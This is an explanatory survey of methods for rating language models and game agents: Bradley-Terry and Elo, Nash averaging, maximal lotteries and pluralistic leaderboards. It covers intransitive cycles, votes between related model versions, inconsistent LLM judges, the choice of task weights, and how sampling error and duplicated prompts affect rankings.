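A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. Under the plain scores, a preview version of the model Yi-Large had a 55% chance of beating the later version, but the preview won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

The 2025 votes cover newer models, but there are only about a thirteenth as many. Together they are enough to reject plain Bradley-Terry, but the estimate for each kind of relative is too uncertain to reject it reliably on its own.

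Unrelated models followed Bradley-Terry closely on average. Bakshi and colleagues plotted the log-odds from each pair's direct results against the log-odds implied by the pair's results against shared opponents. If Bradley-Terry holds, a line fitted to these points should have a slope of 1, and for unrelated pairs the slope was 0.99.

A slope near 1 doesn't rule out cycles, because individual pairs' deviations above and below the line could cancel out. The variance of the votes in the main dataset was about 1.7 times what would be expected from chance. Cycles could contribute to that, but so could changes in the models or the voters over 16 months.

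A better test is whether a statistical model that can represent cycles predicts new votes more accurately. Bakshi and colleagues tried one with four extra numbers per language model, along with other flexible alternatives to Bradley-Terry. They measured accuracy by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Bradley-Terry's log loss was about 1.05 per vote. The flexible alternatives reduced this by at most 0.0002 on randomly held-out votes, and they did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs of language models whose votes they had never seen.

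In a close match, a predicted probability that is off by d adds about 2d² to the log loss, so a gain of 0.2 thousandths is roughly what correcting errors of one percentage point would give. The true cyclic part could be somewhat larger, because estimating the extra numbers also adds error, but there is little sign of strong rock-paper-scissors patterns across the whole pool.

The correction for related models did better, gaining 0.96 thousandths with six extra parameters in total. Nearly all of that gain came from predicting ties, which are more common between related models.

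### How relatives change a Nash average

The multiplier k can't create a cycle. Since k is positive, the log-odds have the same sign as the score gap, so the model with the higher score still wins more often and weak transitivity holds for the whole pool.

Strong transitivity fails, however, which is enough to change the order of the Nash averages. Suppose the leader has a score of 0, an earlier version of it has −0.20, and a model from another lab has −0.25. The leader beats both, so each model's Nash average is its log-odds against the leader.

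| Model | Score | Calculation | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0 | – | 0 |
| Earlier version of the leader | −0.20 | 1.37 × −0.20 | −0.274 |
| Unrelated model | −0.25 | 1 × −0.25 | −0.25 |

The earlier version has the higher score and beats the unrelated model in about 51% of their contests, but it has the lower Nash average. Those contests don't affect either model's Nash average because neither model is in the equilibrium's support.

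On Arena's scale, the multiplier adds about 13 points to the earlier version's deficit. In October 2026 only 31 points separated second place from thirtieth on the overall board, so a penalty of that size could move a model down many places. Although the method was designed to stop copies from affecting ratings, it would penalize only relatives of the leader, and if another lab took first place, the penalty would shift to that lab's models.

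The reversal also depends on how the analyst treats ties. If a tie counts as half a win, as on Arena, the multiplier for versions is 1.19 and the earlier version's Nash average is −0.238, so it stays ahead of the unrelated model.

Ordinary scores are much less sensitive to the effect because they average over many opponents, and about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues adjusted the Bradley-Terry scores to account for related models, no model moved by more than eight points or three places. The main error in the uncorrected scores was that the odds between related models were about 9% too close to even. Direct votes between two versions of a model are therefore a better way to tell whether the new one beats the old one.

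### The case for Elo as a predictor

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) give the strongest defence of ordinary ratings. They tested Bradley-Terry on eight large datasets, including 1.49 million Arena battles between 129 models, and rejected it on all eight. On Arena, the first version of their test found no departure from Bradley-Terry, but a second version, which added terms that can represent cycles, rejected it with a p-value of 0.001. With so many votes, though, even a very small departure can be statistically significant.

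Tang and colleagues then tested which method best predicted each result from the earlier ones. The table gives the average log loss for some of the datasets. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time would score 0.693. Multidimensional Elo uses eight numbers per player and can represent cycles. The method in the last column uses a separate win rate for every pair of players.

| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Separate win rates |
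|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Tang and colleagues explain the differences by splitting the loss into the error that would remain with the method's best possible settings and the error added by learning those settings from the data. A flexible method can reduce the first but usually increases the second. In tennis and StarCraft, each player has so few games that the second dominates, and Elo does best even though its assumptions are false.

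This explanation doesn't fit Arena, where each model has thousands of battles. Tang and colleagues found that the best possible fit of the multidimensional version to Arena data was hardly better than Elo's, so the extra numbers could add very little. That is more direct evidence against strong cycles than Elo's success in tennis.

The extra structure matters in a dataset from the card game Hearthstone, where the "players" are types of deck. The multidimensional version reduces the loss there by 0.0051, which, by the same conversion as before, is like correcting errors of about five percentage points.

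Bertrand and colleagues reported that their alternative to Elo, which also gives each player more than one number, predicted results in real games considerably better than Elo did. They tested it on payoff matrices, and Tang and colleagues object that these are very different from the usual data for rating systems, which records single wins and losses and has no games between most pairs of players.

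Good predictions don't guarantee a correct order, as Tang and colleagues show with an example of five players. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of their games, but the two never meet. The games that do take place are these:

- Player 1 beats player 2 in 99% of games.
- Player 2 beats player 4 in 70%.
- Player 4 beats player 5 in 51%.
- Player 3 beats player 5 in 99%.

Bradley-Terry fits all four results exactly, but it predicts that player 3 has a 98% chance of beating player 2, when player 3 would lose more often than not. The full table satisfies even strong transitivity, so the error comes entirely from applying the product rule to results that aren't additive.

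Arena has similar gaps. In the votes that Bakshi and colleagues used, only 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs had at least 50 decisive votes. Nash averaging doesn't solve the problem, because it needs a payoff for every pair, so missing payoffs must be estimated. If they are estimated with Bradley-Terry, its errors also affect the equilibrium.

### Cycles in games

Most of the evidence for strong cycles comes from games. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the amount of cycling varies with skill. Very weak players have few ways to counter one another. At middling levels there are many styles, and players of similar overall skill can have lopsided results because one style counters another. Near the top, skill decides most results and the cycles shrink. A plot with skill on the vertical axis and the amount of cycling as the width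 looks like a spinning top.

The Go programs fit this pattern, since the full AlphaGo beat all three programs in the cycle. If language models do too, cycles should be more common in the middle of a leaderboard than among the best models. But it isn't clear what the top of the spinning top would be for open-ended chat, or how close current models are to it.

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) give one of the few direct counts of cycles among language models. Eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which two of the eight players secretly try to eliminate the other six, and the six try to identify the two and vote them out. The researchers counted a win for one model over another whenever it scored higher in the same game.

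The full data contained no cycles. Random resamples of the games contained an average of 0.047 cycles, and samples of only 1,000 games contained an average of 2.048. Cycles that disappear as the number of games grows are probably due to chance.

Poker results are more likely to contain a cycle. Ten models played heads-up Texas hold'em, 20,000 hands per pair. GPT-5 mini lost far more chips than any other model, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only two other models. Unless those two were the Gemini models, there is a cycle in which Grok 4 beats GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 mini beats a Gemini model, and that Gemini model beats or draws with Grok 4.

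Even a real cycle of this kind would not affect the Nash equilibrium, because GPT-5.2 beat all nine of its opponents, with win rates from 57% to 76%. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an early set of Arena votes, where GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although no single ranking fitted all the pairwise results.

Nash averaging depends more on whether some model is unbeaten than on the total number of cycles. Evidence on whether a model is unbeaten is much weaker for today's closely matched leaders than for GPT-4 in 2023. On Arena's overall board in October 2026, the runner-up would beat the leader if its win rate in that match were about three percentage points higher than predicted, but an error of that size would add almost nothing to the average log loss over all votes. The prediction tests can show that strong cycles are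 rare in the pool as a whole, but they provide little evidence about a small cycle among the top few models. No count for Arena's current leaders seems to have been published by December 2026.

In the persuasion game described with alpha-rank, the cycle of best replies ran between senders and receivers, so it doesn't show that the same models would form a cycle in an ordinary head-to-head contest.

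### Cycles from pooled votes

Pooling can create a cycle even if each group of voters fits Bradley-Terry perfectly. Suppose that three equally large groups rank three models as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

In each group, the first model beats the second 70% of the time, and the second beats the third 70% of the time. By the product rule, the first beats the third 84% of the time. When all the votes are pooled, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 52% of the time.

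Strong disagreement between the groups therefore produces only a weak cycle in the pool. The cycle also requires groups of similar size. If any group has more than about 37% of the voters, one of the three results reverses and the pool has a consistent order.

Nash averaging would give all three models the same rating in the pooled table. Equal ratings summarize the disagreement fairly, but a ranking for group 1 alone, which puts A first, would be more useful to a member of that group. Okahara and colleagues note that researchers often explain intransitivity as a mixture of consistent orders, so this problem may be common wherever cycles appear.

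Rankings seem to differ between groups of Arena users. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted separate Bradley-Terry scores for languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places between the overall ranking and the language-family rankings. Grok 4, one of the five, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

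The size of these differences is hard to judge. Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, in which a model appears only about twice on average. They also tested each ranking on the votes they used to fit it, so a ranking could look accurate by fitting noise. Fitting each group's ranking on half its votes and testing it on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

Two of their other findings are weaker than they look. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair of models. But if one model wins 64% of its contests with another, 72% of their votes cancel, so moderately close matches would produce this figure even if all groups of users agreed. They also found five rankings that together "cover" over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if any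 of the five gives the winning model a high enough probability of winning. Two rankings, one with widely spaced scores and the other its exact reverse, could cover nearly every vote without describing any real group of users.

Differences between tasks are easier to establish in the Game Arena results. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker. GPT-5.2 came first in poker, fourth in chess and third in Werewolf. These differences don't produce a cycle if each game counts as one vote, because the eight models that played all three games then fall into a consistent order, with Gemini 3 Pro first and GPT-5 mini last.

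Pooling different topics also doesn't explain why votes between related models are so decisive. Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and scored each model separately on each topic. The multipliers grew slightly instead of disappearing, though there could still be differences within topics.

### Inconsistent judges

Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge instead of human voters, and a judge's inconsistencies can create cycles unrelated to the models being compared. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. The judge compared three models' answers in pairs, seeing each pair twice in each order. Xu and colleagues then calculated the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences were intransitive.

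| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clear leader, two close models | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close models, one clearly weaker | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

If a judge tossed a coin for each pair, a quarter of the triples would be circular. GPT-3.5 Turbo was not far from that rate, even when the models it compared differed clearly in strength. GPT-4 Turbo was much more consistent, and produced circular triples most often when all three models were close in strength. Both judges are now old, and these rates may not apply to current ones.

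Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models compare pairs of people who needed housing or emergency care and decide who should have priority. The share of circular triples stayed roughly constant as the groups grew, up to 698 people. Pokharel and colleagues contrast this with a version of Bradley-Terry in which the share falls with the square of the number of people.

That contrast is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry. Pokharel and colleagues' version of the model assumes that people are equally spaced in priority, so adding more people stretches the scale and makes most comparisons easier. But they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets from a fixed group. On average, a random subset has the same share of circular triples as the full group, whatever produced the judgements.

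Among the judges, Llama produced the smallest share of circular triples on all four datasets, but Qwen's final rankings were the most similar from one run to the next. A judge can therefore produce many circular triples and still give a repeatable ranking, perhaps because the triples are similar in each run or their effects average out.

Reward models, which learn to predict human preferences between answers, give some indication of how much cycles matter for single answers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added an explicit cyclic part to an ordinary reward model. With the small model Gemma 2B, this improved results on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 1.23%. The improvement was particularly clear on questions with several equally good answers, so some of it may come from handling ties better.

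Averaging over many prompts removes most of a judge's inconsistency. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they combined GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on all the instructions. A few cycles appeared when they called the judge only once per comparison and randomized the order of the answers, which leaves more noise and position bias in the results.

The averaged results were still not additive, so a model's rank could depend on which opponent the benchmark used as its fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues solved this without computing an equilibrium, by comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Arena's leaderboard from 95.0% to 96.4%.

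## Equilibrium weights against voting rules and chosen weights

When Nash averaging rates models on tasks, the task weights come from an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) argue that the method needs scores on a common scale and ignores most of the tasks, and that adding agents to the pool can change its ratings a great deal. They instead propose an election in which the tasks are the voters and the evaluator chooses how many votes each task gets.

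### Four Atari games out of 54

Their main evidence comes from published scores of eight learning programs on 54 Atari games. Most are variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), and the strongest, Rainbow, combines several earlier improvements to DQN.

With raw scores, the equilibrium would put all its weight on *Skiing*, because the task player tries to minimize scores and every program scores below −10,000 in *Skiing*, far lower than in any other game. Lanctot and colleagues therefore rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1, as Balduzzi and colleagues had done. They computed the ratings for the eight programs, then added a human and a random player and recomputed them.

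| | Eight programs | With the human and the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Games with any weight | *Assault* 36%, *Boxing* 29%, *Breakout* 26%, *Venture* 9% | *Montezuma's Revenge* 40%, *Breakout* 39%, *Gopher* 17%, *Asterix* 3% |
| Joint first | A3C, distributional DQN, Rainbow, dueling DQN | A3C, distributional DQN, Rainbow, the human |
| Their rating | 0.389 | 0.425 |

Only *Breakout* has weight in both columns. Dueling DQN lost its share of first place although none of its raw scores had changed.

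Some of this may come from the rescaling. If each game's scale runs from the lowest score in the pool to the highest, adding the human lowers the best program's rescaled score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from 1 to much less. The game then becomes "hard" even though no program plays it differently. So the objections about scales and about the pool overlap.

The same thing happened with language models. AgentBench tests them as agents on eight tasks, such as using a database, solving puzzles and shopping online. GPT-4 came first of 25 models on every task except web shopping. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the other 13.5% on household tasks. With those weights, GPT-4 tied for first with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.889.

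### Why the adversary keeps so few tasks

The weights and the rating are enough to reconstruct the scores behind the tie, assuming that the best score on each task counts as 1 and that GPT-3.5 Turbo had the best score in web shopping.

| Model | Household tasks (weight 13.5%) | Web shopping (weight 86.5%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

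If the agent player always chose GPT-4, the task player would always choose web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 scores below 1. The agent player would then do better with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the task player would respond by choosing household tasks. The equilibrium task weights give the two models the same average score. GPT-4 trails by 0.13 in web shopping and leads by 0.82 in household tasks, so web shopping needs about six times the weight to balance them. The other six tasks get no weight because the mixture of the two models scores at least as high on them as on these two.

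A slight weakness on one task therefore cancels a large advantage on another. With these figures, the agent player would still choose GPT-4 about 86% of the time, but the payoff rating doesn't reflect this because every model in the support has the same rating.

The number of agents also limits how many tasks can receive weight. When a two-player zero-sum game has exactly one equilibrium, both players mix over the same number of moves. With eight agents, that equilibrium can therefore put weight on at most eight games, however many the collection contains. In the Atari study, deleting the 50 games without weight would leave every rating unchanged.

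This may suit an evaluator who expects to face the worst tasks. For others it is a poor use of the data, and not all game-theoretic ratings do it. When Lanctot and colleagues ran alpha-rank on the scores of the same eight programs, all 54 games received some weight, from 0.5% to 5.7% (equal weights would be 1.9%), and Rainbow alone ranked first.

### Tasks as voters

A voting rule treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores, then combines the rankings. Scores in seconds, points and percentages need no common scale because the rule uses only the rankings. If one task matters more than the others, the evaluator can give it more votes.

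Gemp and colleagues keep the game but use an equilibrium that needs rankings rather than numerical scores, and they tried it on Atari agents. The agent player needs only a ranking of the agents on each task. But the task player needs a ranking of the tasks for each agent, so someone must still decide, for example, whether GPT-4 is worse at shopping or at housework.

A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate that beats every other candidate in a majority of the votes. The Condorcet winners were Rainbow on Atari and GPT-4 on AgentBench, and every voting rule that Lanctot and colleagues tried ranked them first. Adding the human and the random player to the Atari data hardly changed the order of the eight programs.

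The human's rank varied more with the voting rule. Plurality, which counts only first places, ranked the human first, with 19 games to Rainbow's 11. The Borda rule, which gives points for every place, ranked the human sixth, and several rules based on head-to-head majorities ranked the human seventh. An evaluator who uses voting instead of equilibrium weights still has to choose a voting rule, and that choice can determine where an agent ranks if it is excellent at some games and poor at others.

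### Maximal lotteries

The rule that Lanctot and colleagues recommend is the *maximal lottery*. Let M(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p, which gives each candidate a probability, is maximal if

pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every other lottery q.

In other words, no candidate and no mixture of candidates beats p in expected majority margin. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. As Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, others have rediscovered it under different names. One is the *von Neumann winner*, a term from research on learning from human preferences.

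A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy in the game whose payoffs are the margins. If models meet head to head and margins are measured as shares of the votes, each margin is twice the difference between the win rate and one half. The lottery is then the same mixture that Nash averaging computes from win rates. The rankings still differ, because Lanctot and colleagues rank models by their probability in the lottery, while Nash averaging ranks them by their payoff against it.

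When agents are evaluated on tasks, the games are different. In the margin game, both players pick agents and neither picks tasks. The tasks only supply the votes, so each task contributes to the margins with the weight the evaluator gave it.

The case for this rule over other voting rules rests on three properties:

| Voting rule | A Condorcet winner always comes first | Copies of a candidate don't matter | If two groups of voters agree, merging them keeps the result |
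|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, Borda, plurality | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland, Kemeny–Young | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule that always names a definite winner can have the properties in both the first and the last column. The maximal lottery has both because it returns probabilities instead. This is a drawback on a leaderboard, where readers expect a ranking.

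### A pentathlon

Lanctot and colleagues illustrate the rule with three agents, A, B and C, who compete in five events. C wins two events with A second and B third. The other three events end A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, C, A. The margins are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| B | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | 0 |

C beats each of the others in three of the five events, so the maximal lottery gives C a probability of 1. Elo gives A and C the same rating, because A's win rates of 80% and 40% add up to the same total as C's two rates of 60%.

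Suppose that B overtakes C for second place in the event that ended A, C, B. B then beats C by three events to two, and the results form a cycle in which A beats B by 3, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1. As with the Go programs, each agent's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C gets 60% and A and B get 20% each. Against this mixture, A gains 3 × 0.2 from B and loses 1 × 0.6 to C, so it breaks even, as do B and C.

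One swap between second and third place has reduced C's share of the lottery by 40 percentage points and raised B's from zero to a tie with A, even though A still beats B in four of the five events. A's share can even rise when A does worse. If B also finished ahead of A in one of the events that C won, A's margin over B would fall from 3 to 1 and all three shares would become one third, which is an increase for A.

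### From a lottery to a full ranking

A maximal lottery often puts all its probability on one agent and leaves the rest unranked. *Iterative maximal lotteries* produce a full ranking by computing a maximal lottery, placing the agents with positive probability on the top level, removing them, and repeating with the rest. An agent's score is the number of levels below its own plus its probability in its level's lottery. In the original pentathlon, C gets 3, A gets 2 and B gets 1.

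On AgentBench this produced 17 levels for 25 models. GPT-4 scored 17.00, and each of the next five models was alone on its level. On the seventh level, ChatGLM scored 10.56 and Google's text-bison-001 scored 10.43. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one level higher, differed from text-bison-001 by only 0.07 in overall benchmark score but beat it on more tasks.

Lanctot and colleagues take this as evidence of a difference in quality that the benchmark's average hides. With eight tasks as voters, that difference is rather fragile. Without ties, the narrowest majority is five tasks to three, and reversing the result on one task makes it four to four. The levels are also equally spaced, whether a model beats the next one on five tasks or on all eight.

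Exact ties cause a further problem, because the rule doesn't specify which maximal lottery to use when there are several. A3C and dueling DQN each beat the other on the same number of Atari games, so any split of probability between them is valid. A3C ranked higher among the eight programs, with 98% of the probability on their level, but dueling DQN ranked higher, with 83%, when two players were added. Their order changed only because the solver returned a different split. Nash averaging's maximum-entropy rule would give each of them one half. Lanctot and colleagues think that Nash averaging could also be repeated level by level, though the agents on each level would all have the same rating.

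### Predicting Diplomacy games

A ranking should help predict results that weren't used to produce it. Lanctot and colleagues tested this on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, alliances and betrayal. Their data covered 31,049 games between 52,958 people on the site webDiplomacy. They treated each game as one vote that ranked its seven players by the number of supply centres each held at the end.

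They repeatedly set aside 3,000 games at random, ranked the players from the rest, and counted how many of the 21 pairs in each held-out game the ranking put in the wrong order. Over 50 splits, Copeland's rule, which scores each player by how many opponents that player beats head to head, made the fewest errors. Approval voting, which counts finishes in the top two or the top three, also did significantly better than Elo. Plurality was slightly but not significantly better than Elo, and Borda was significantly worse.

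So some simple voting rules can predict better than Elo, at least in a game with seven players and shifting alliances. The result doesn't support maximal lotteries in particular, because the comparison didn't include them (their margin matrix would have had about 2.8 billion entries).

Uneven participation may also have helped the winning rules. People in the data played only about four games each on average, but some played many more. Copeland and approval scores tend to grow with the number of games, whereas Elo has no built-in bonus for playing more. If frequent players are also better players, that bonus would improve the predictions. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that uneven participation could affect the results but didn't correct for it. On a leaderboard for language models, the operator decides how often each model appears, so the number of battles would be a much worse guide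 to strength.

### What a ranking leaves out

Votes show which model did better on each task, but not by how much. Suppose model X scores 51%, 51% and 10% on three tasks and Y scores 50%, 50% and 90%. X wins the election by two tasks to one, although Y's average is 63% and X's is 37%. In Nash averaging, as Lanctot and colleagues put it, one expected win of 10 counts for more than seven wins of 1, whereas in an election the seven wins prevail.

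Which of these is better depends on whether scores are comparable across tasks. Percentages of solved problems may be close enough to compare, but points in *Skiing* and *Breakout* are not, so voting avoids an arbitrary conversion there. However, voting treats a lead of one percentage point, which could easily be noise, the same as a lead of 80. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that research on *distortion*, which studies how much value a voting rule can lose by using only rankings, might help recover some of the lost information.

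### Are repeated prompts a bias?

The sharpest disagreement is over whether copies of a task should affect a rating. Balduzzi and colleagues want ratings to ignore them. Lanctot and colleagues reject this requirement because it prevents evaluators from giving a task more weight by repeating it.

Liu and colleagues reply that voting gives an open leaderboard only half the protection it needs. A suitable voting rule stops a company from gaining by entering its model many times, but not from gaining by submitting many copies of a prompt that its model answers well. When prompts are voters, each copy adds a vote, so their Arena-Hard attack, in which copied prompts lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's place in the Elo ranking, would be a case of ballot stuffing.

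The earlier example of agents P, Q and R shows how few added tasks can change the result of an election. P has the best score on tasks 1 and 2, R has the best on task 3, and Q is second on all three. In an election, P beats both others by two tasks to one. Adding task 3b, the minor variant of task 3, makes every pair tie at two to two. One more variant would make R the Condorcet winner. Adding task 3b did not change the Nash averages.

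No voting rule in the usual sense could fix this, because if repeated ballots made no difference, a vote of 99 to 1 would have the same result as a vote of 1 to 1. Liu and colleagues accept this and say that ignoring repeated votes would go against the spirit of social choice theory.

But tasks may not deserve the equal treatment that voters get. Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out that benchmark designers have no inherent duty to treat tasks equally, and already know that some tasks are near-duplicates. The weights Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose for near-copies take a middle position. Every task keeps a weight above zero, whereas in an equilibrium new tasks can reduce the weight of old ones to zero.

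*BenchScope* (2026) examined a composite ranking based on six benchmarks, two of which, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the composite counted nearly the same information twice. When MMLU-Pro was removed, the overall ranking stayed similar and nine of the top ten models remained in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth. The leader also changed in 19% of trials with moderate random changes to the weights. Redundancy can therefore decide which model ranks first, but so can any other reasonable choice of weights. Exact clone invariance wouldn't settle this case, because the two benchmarks are highly correlated but not identical.

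The two sides seem to have different collections in mind. Repetition is evidence of what people want if a thousand of them ask for help with similar spreadsheets, but it is little evidence of importance if a benchmark contains a thousand algebra problems because they are easy to write. If one company sends the same prompt a thousand times, it should probably count once. The payoffs alone don't distinguish these cases, and neither an equilibrium nor a voting rule takes into account who sent the prompt. Limiting how much each person counts would prevent some of the abuse while keeping the evidence of demand, provided that the site can tell people apart.

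### When users disagree

Even with honest votes and sensible weights, a single election can leave a large minority without any of the models it prefers. Khalaf and colleagues found this when they applied maximal lotteries to Arena data. The lottery for the pooled votes put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well overall but less well in some languages.

Their example with two languages shows how abruptly the lottery can change. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. The only difference among Spanish speakers is that model 3 beats model 1, which makes a cycle. All the margins are equal. If 51% of the votes are English, model 1 gets the whole lottery. If 49% are English, models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each.

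A *robust lottery* is the mixture with the best guaranteed result over a range of possible user mixes. With full protection for every group, the lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes that Khalaf and colleagues had held back, the worst-off groups' win rates rose and the best-off groups' fell modestly. Robust lotteries lose the merging property, because two sets of groups can agree on a robust lottery that is no longer the best one when the sets are combined. They also require someone to decide which groups to protect.

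Two of the same researchers also helped to design a leaderboard that doesn't need a list of groups. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, start from the idea that a user tries the top few models and keeps the one they like best. They call a set W of k models *locally stable* if, for every model a outside it,

share of users who prefer a to every model in W ≤ 1/k.

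A stable ranking must satisfy this at every cut-off, for the top two, the top three and so on.

They compare two imaginary populations that rank six models, a to f. In the divided population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. The mixed population consists of ten equal groups with assorted rankings. In both, each model beats every later one in the alphabet by 60% to 40%, so Bradley-Terry gives the order a, b, c, d, e, f. The top three serve everyone well in the mixed population, where everyone's favourite is a, b or c. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than the one third that stability allows. Moving f up to third place would make the top three stable.

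The example counts against equilibrium methods as much as against Bradley-Terry. Both populations produce the same table of pairwise results, and in both, model a beats every other model. Nash averaging, alpha-rank and the maximal lottery all start from that table, which doesn't show which votes came from the same person, so they can't distinguish the two populations either.

To get it, Haghtalab and colleagues ask each user for several comparisons, with the number growing roughly in proportion to k. Their algorithm picks a small set of models that satisfies many users, then another for the users who remain unsatisfied, and continues until it has k models. To produce a ranking, it finds sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and lists them one after another.

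The proven guarantee is weak. With a set of k models, up to about 16/k of users may still prefer some model outside the set, and for a ranking the bound rises to about 64/k. The ranking bound is above 100% for any list of fewer than 64 models, so it guarantees nothing on a normal leaderboard, and the support for the method comes from simulations.

The main simulation used about 140,000 Arena votes. Haghtalab and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking of the 20 highest-ranked models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then generated artificial users, each with a scrambled version of one category's ranking. A parameter φ controlled the scrambling, and each reversed pair of models made a ranking less likely by a factor of φ.

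| Scrambling | Where the overall Bradley-Terry ranking was unstable | Where the new rankings were unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Slight (φ = 0.1) | Top 4 and top 5 | Nowhere |
| Moderate (φ = 0.5) | Top 5 | Nowhere |
| Heavy (φ = 0.9) | Nowhere | Nowhere |

Instability in the top five means that more than 20% of the simulated users preferred one particular outside model to all five. This makes it plausible that Arena's ranking neglects a sizeable group, but it doesn't establish that real users have these preferences. The simulation treats each category as a separate kind of person, but the same person may ask for both code and poems. Sampling error in the 20 category rankings would also look like disagreement. A direct test would need many comparisons from each user, chosen in response to earlier answers, which the stored votes can't provide.

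Stability has an advantage when a leaderboard is crowded with near-copies. If several versions of one model fill the top places, they please the same users, so a group that prefers something else is more likely to exceed the limit. But a model's place on such a list doesn't show that it beats the models below it. In the divided population, f comes third although it loses to every other model, because it is the favourite of 40% of the users.

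## Sampling error and manipulation

All of these ratings start from measured results, which contain chance errors and sometimes dishonest votes. In an example with three models, A beats B in 60% of contests, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in only 51%. Because A beats both B and C, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A. On the win-rate scale, the Nash averages are 0 for A, −0.01 for C and −0.10 for B.

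An analyst has to estimate these true rates from votes. With 400 votes between A and C, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and C wins more votes than A about a third of the time. The table shows what happens if A wins only 49% of those votes and the other two estimates equal their true rates.

| | A wins 51% of votes against C | A wins 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium shares of A, B and C | 1, 0, 0 | 0.48, 0.05, 0.48 |
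| Nash average of B | −0.10 | 0 |
| Bradley-Terry lead of A over B, in Arena points | 26 | 21 |

B moves from last place to a tie for first, although none of the misleading votes involved B. Balduzzi and colleagues' example has the same kind of jump, but here ordinary sampling error causes it. The Bradley-Terry order stays A, B, C.

The mistaken mixture matters little, because no model truly gains more than about 0.01 against it, but B's rating is off by 0.10.

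The analyst would need about 6,800 votes comparing A and C to cut the chance of picking the wrong winner to 5%. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li et al., 2026) puts the usual number on Arena at tens to hundreds per pair.

In a larger pool, the leader is more likely to lose at least one match by chance. Suppose it truly beats each of 20 rivals 55% of the time. With 50 votes per pair, each rival has about a 20% chance of winning more votes than the leader, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%. With 400 votes per pair, the chance of at least one such upset is still about a third. On sparse data, a tie for first place under Nash averaging may therefore be due only to too few votes.

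### Few match-ups or all of them

A model's Nash average counts only its results against models in the support. If one leader has all the weight, every other model's rating comes from a single match-up. Bradley-Terry uses every vote on a model. In the approximation that Oyarhoseini and colleagues use, the variance of model i's score is

1 / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)

where wᵢⱼ is the number of votes between i and j, and pᵢⱼ is the predicted chance that i wins.

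With 40 closely matched models and 200 votes per pair, each model appears in 7,800 votes, and its Bradley-Terry score has a standard error of about 4 Arena points. Its log-odds against the leader are estimated from 200 of those votes and have a standard error of about 25 points. Second and thirtieth place on Arena's October 2026 board are 31 points apart, so Nash averages computed from this many votes could hardly order those models.

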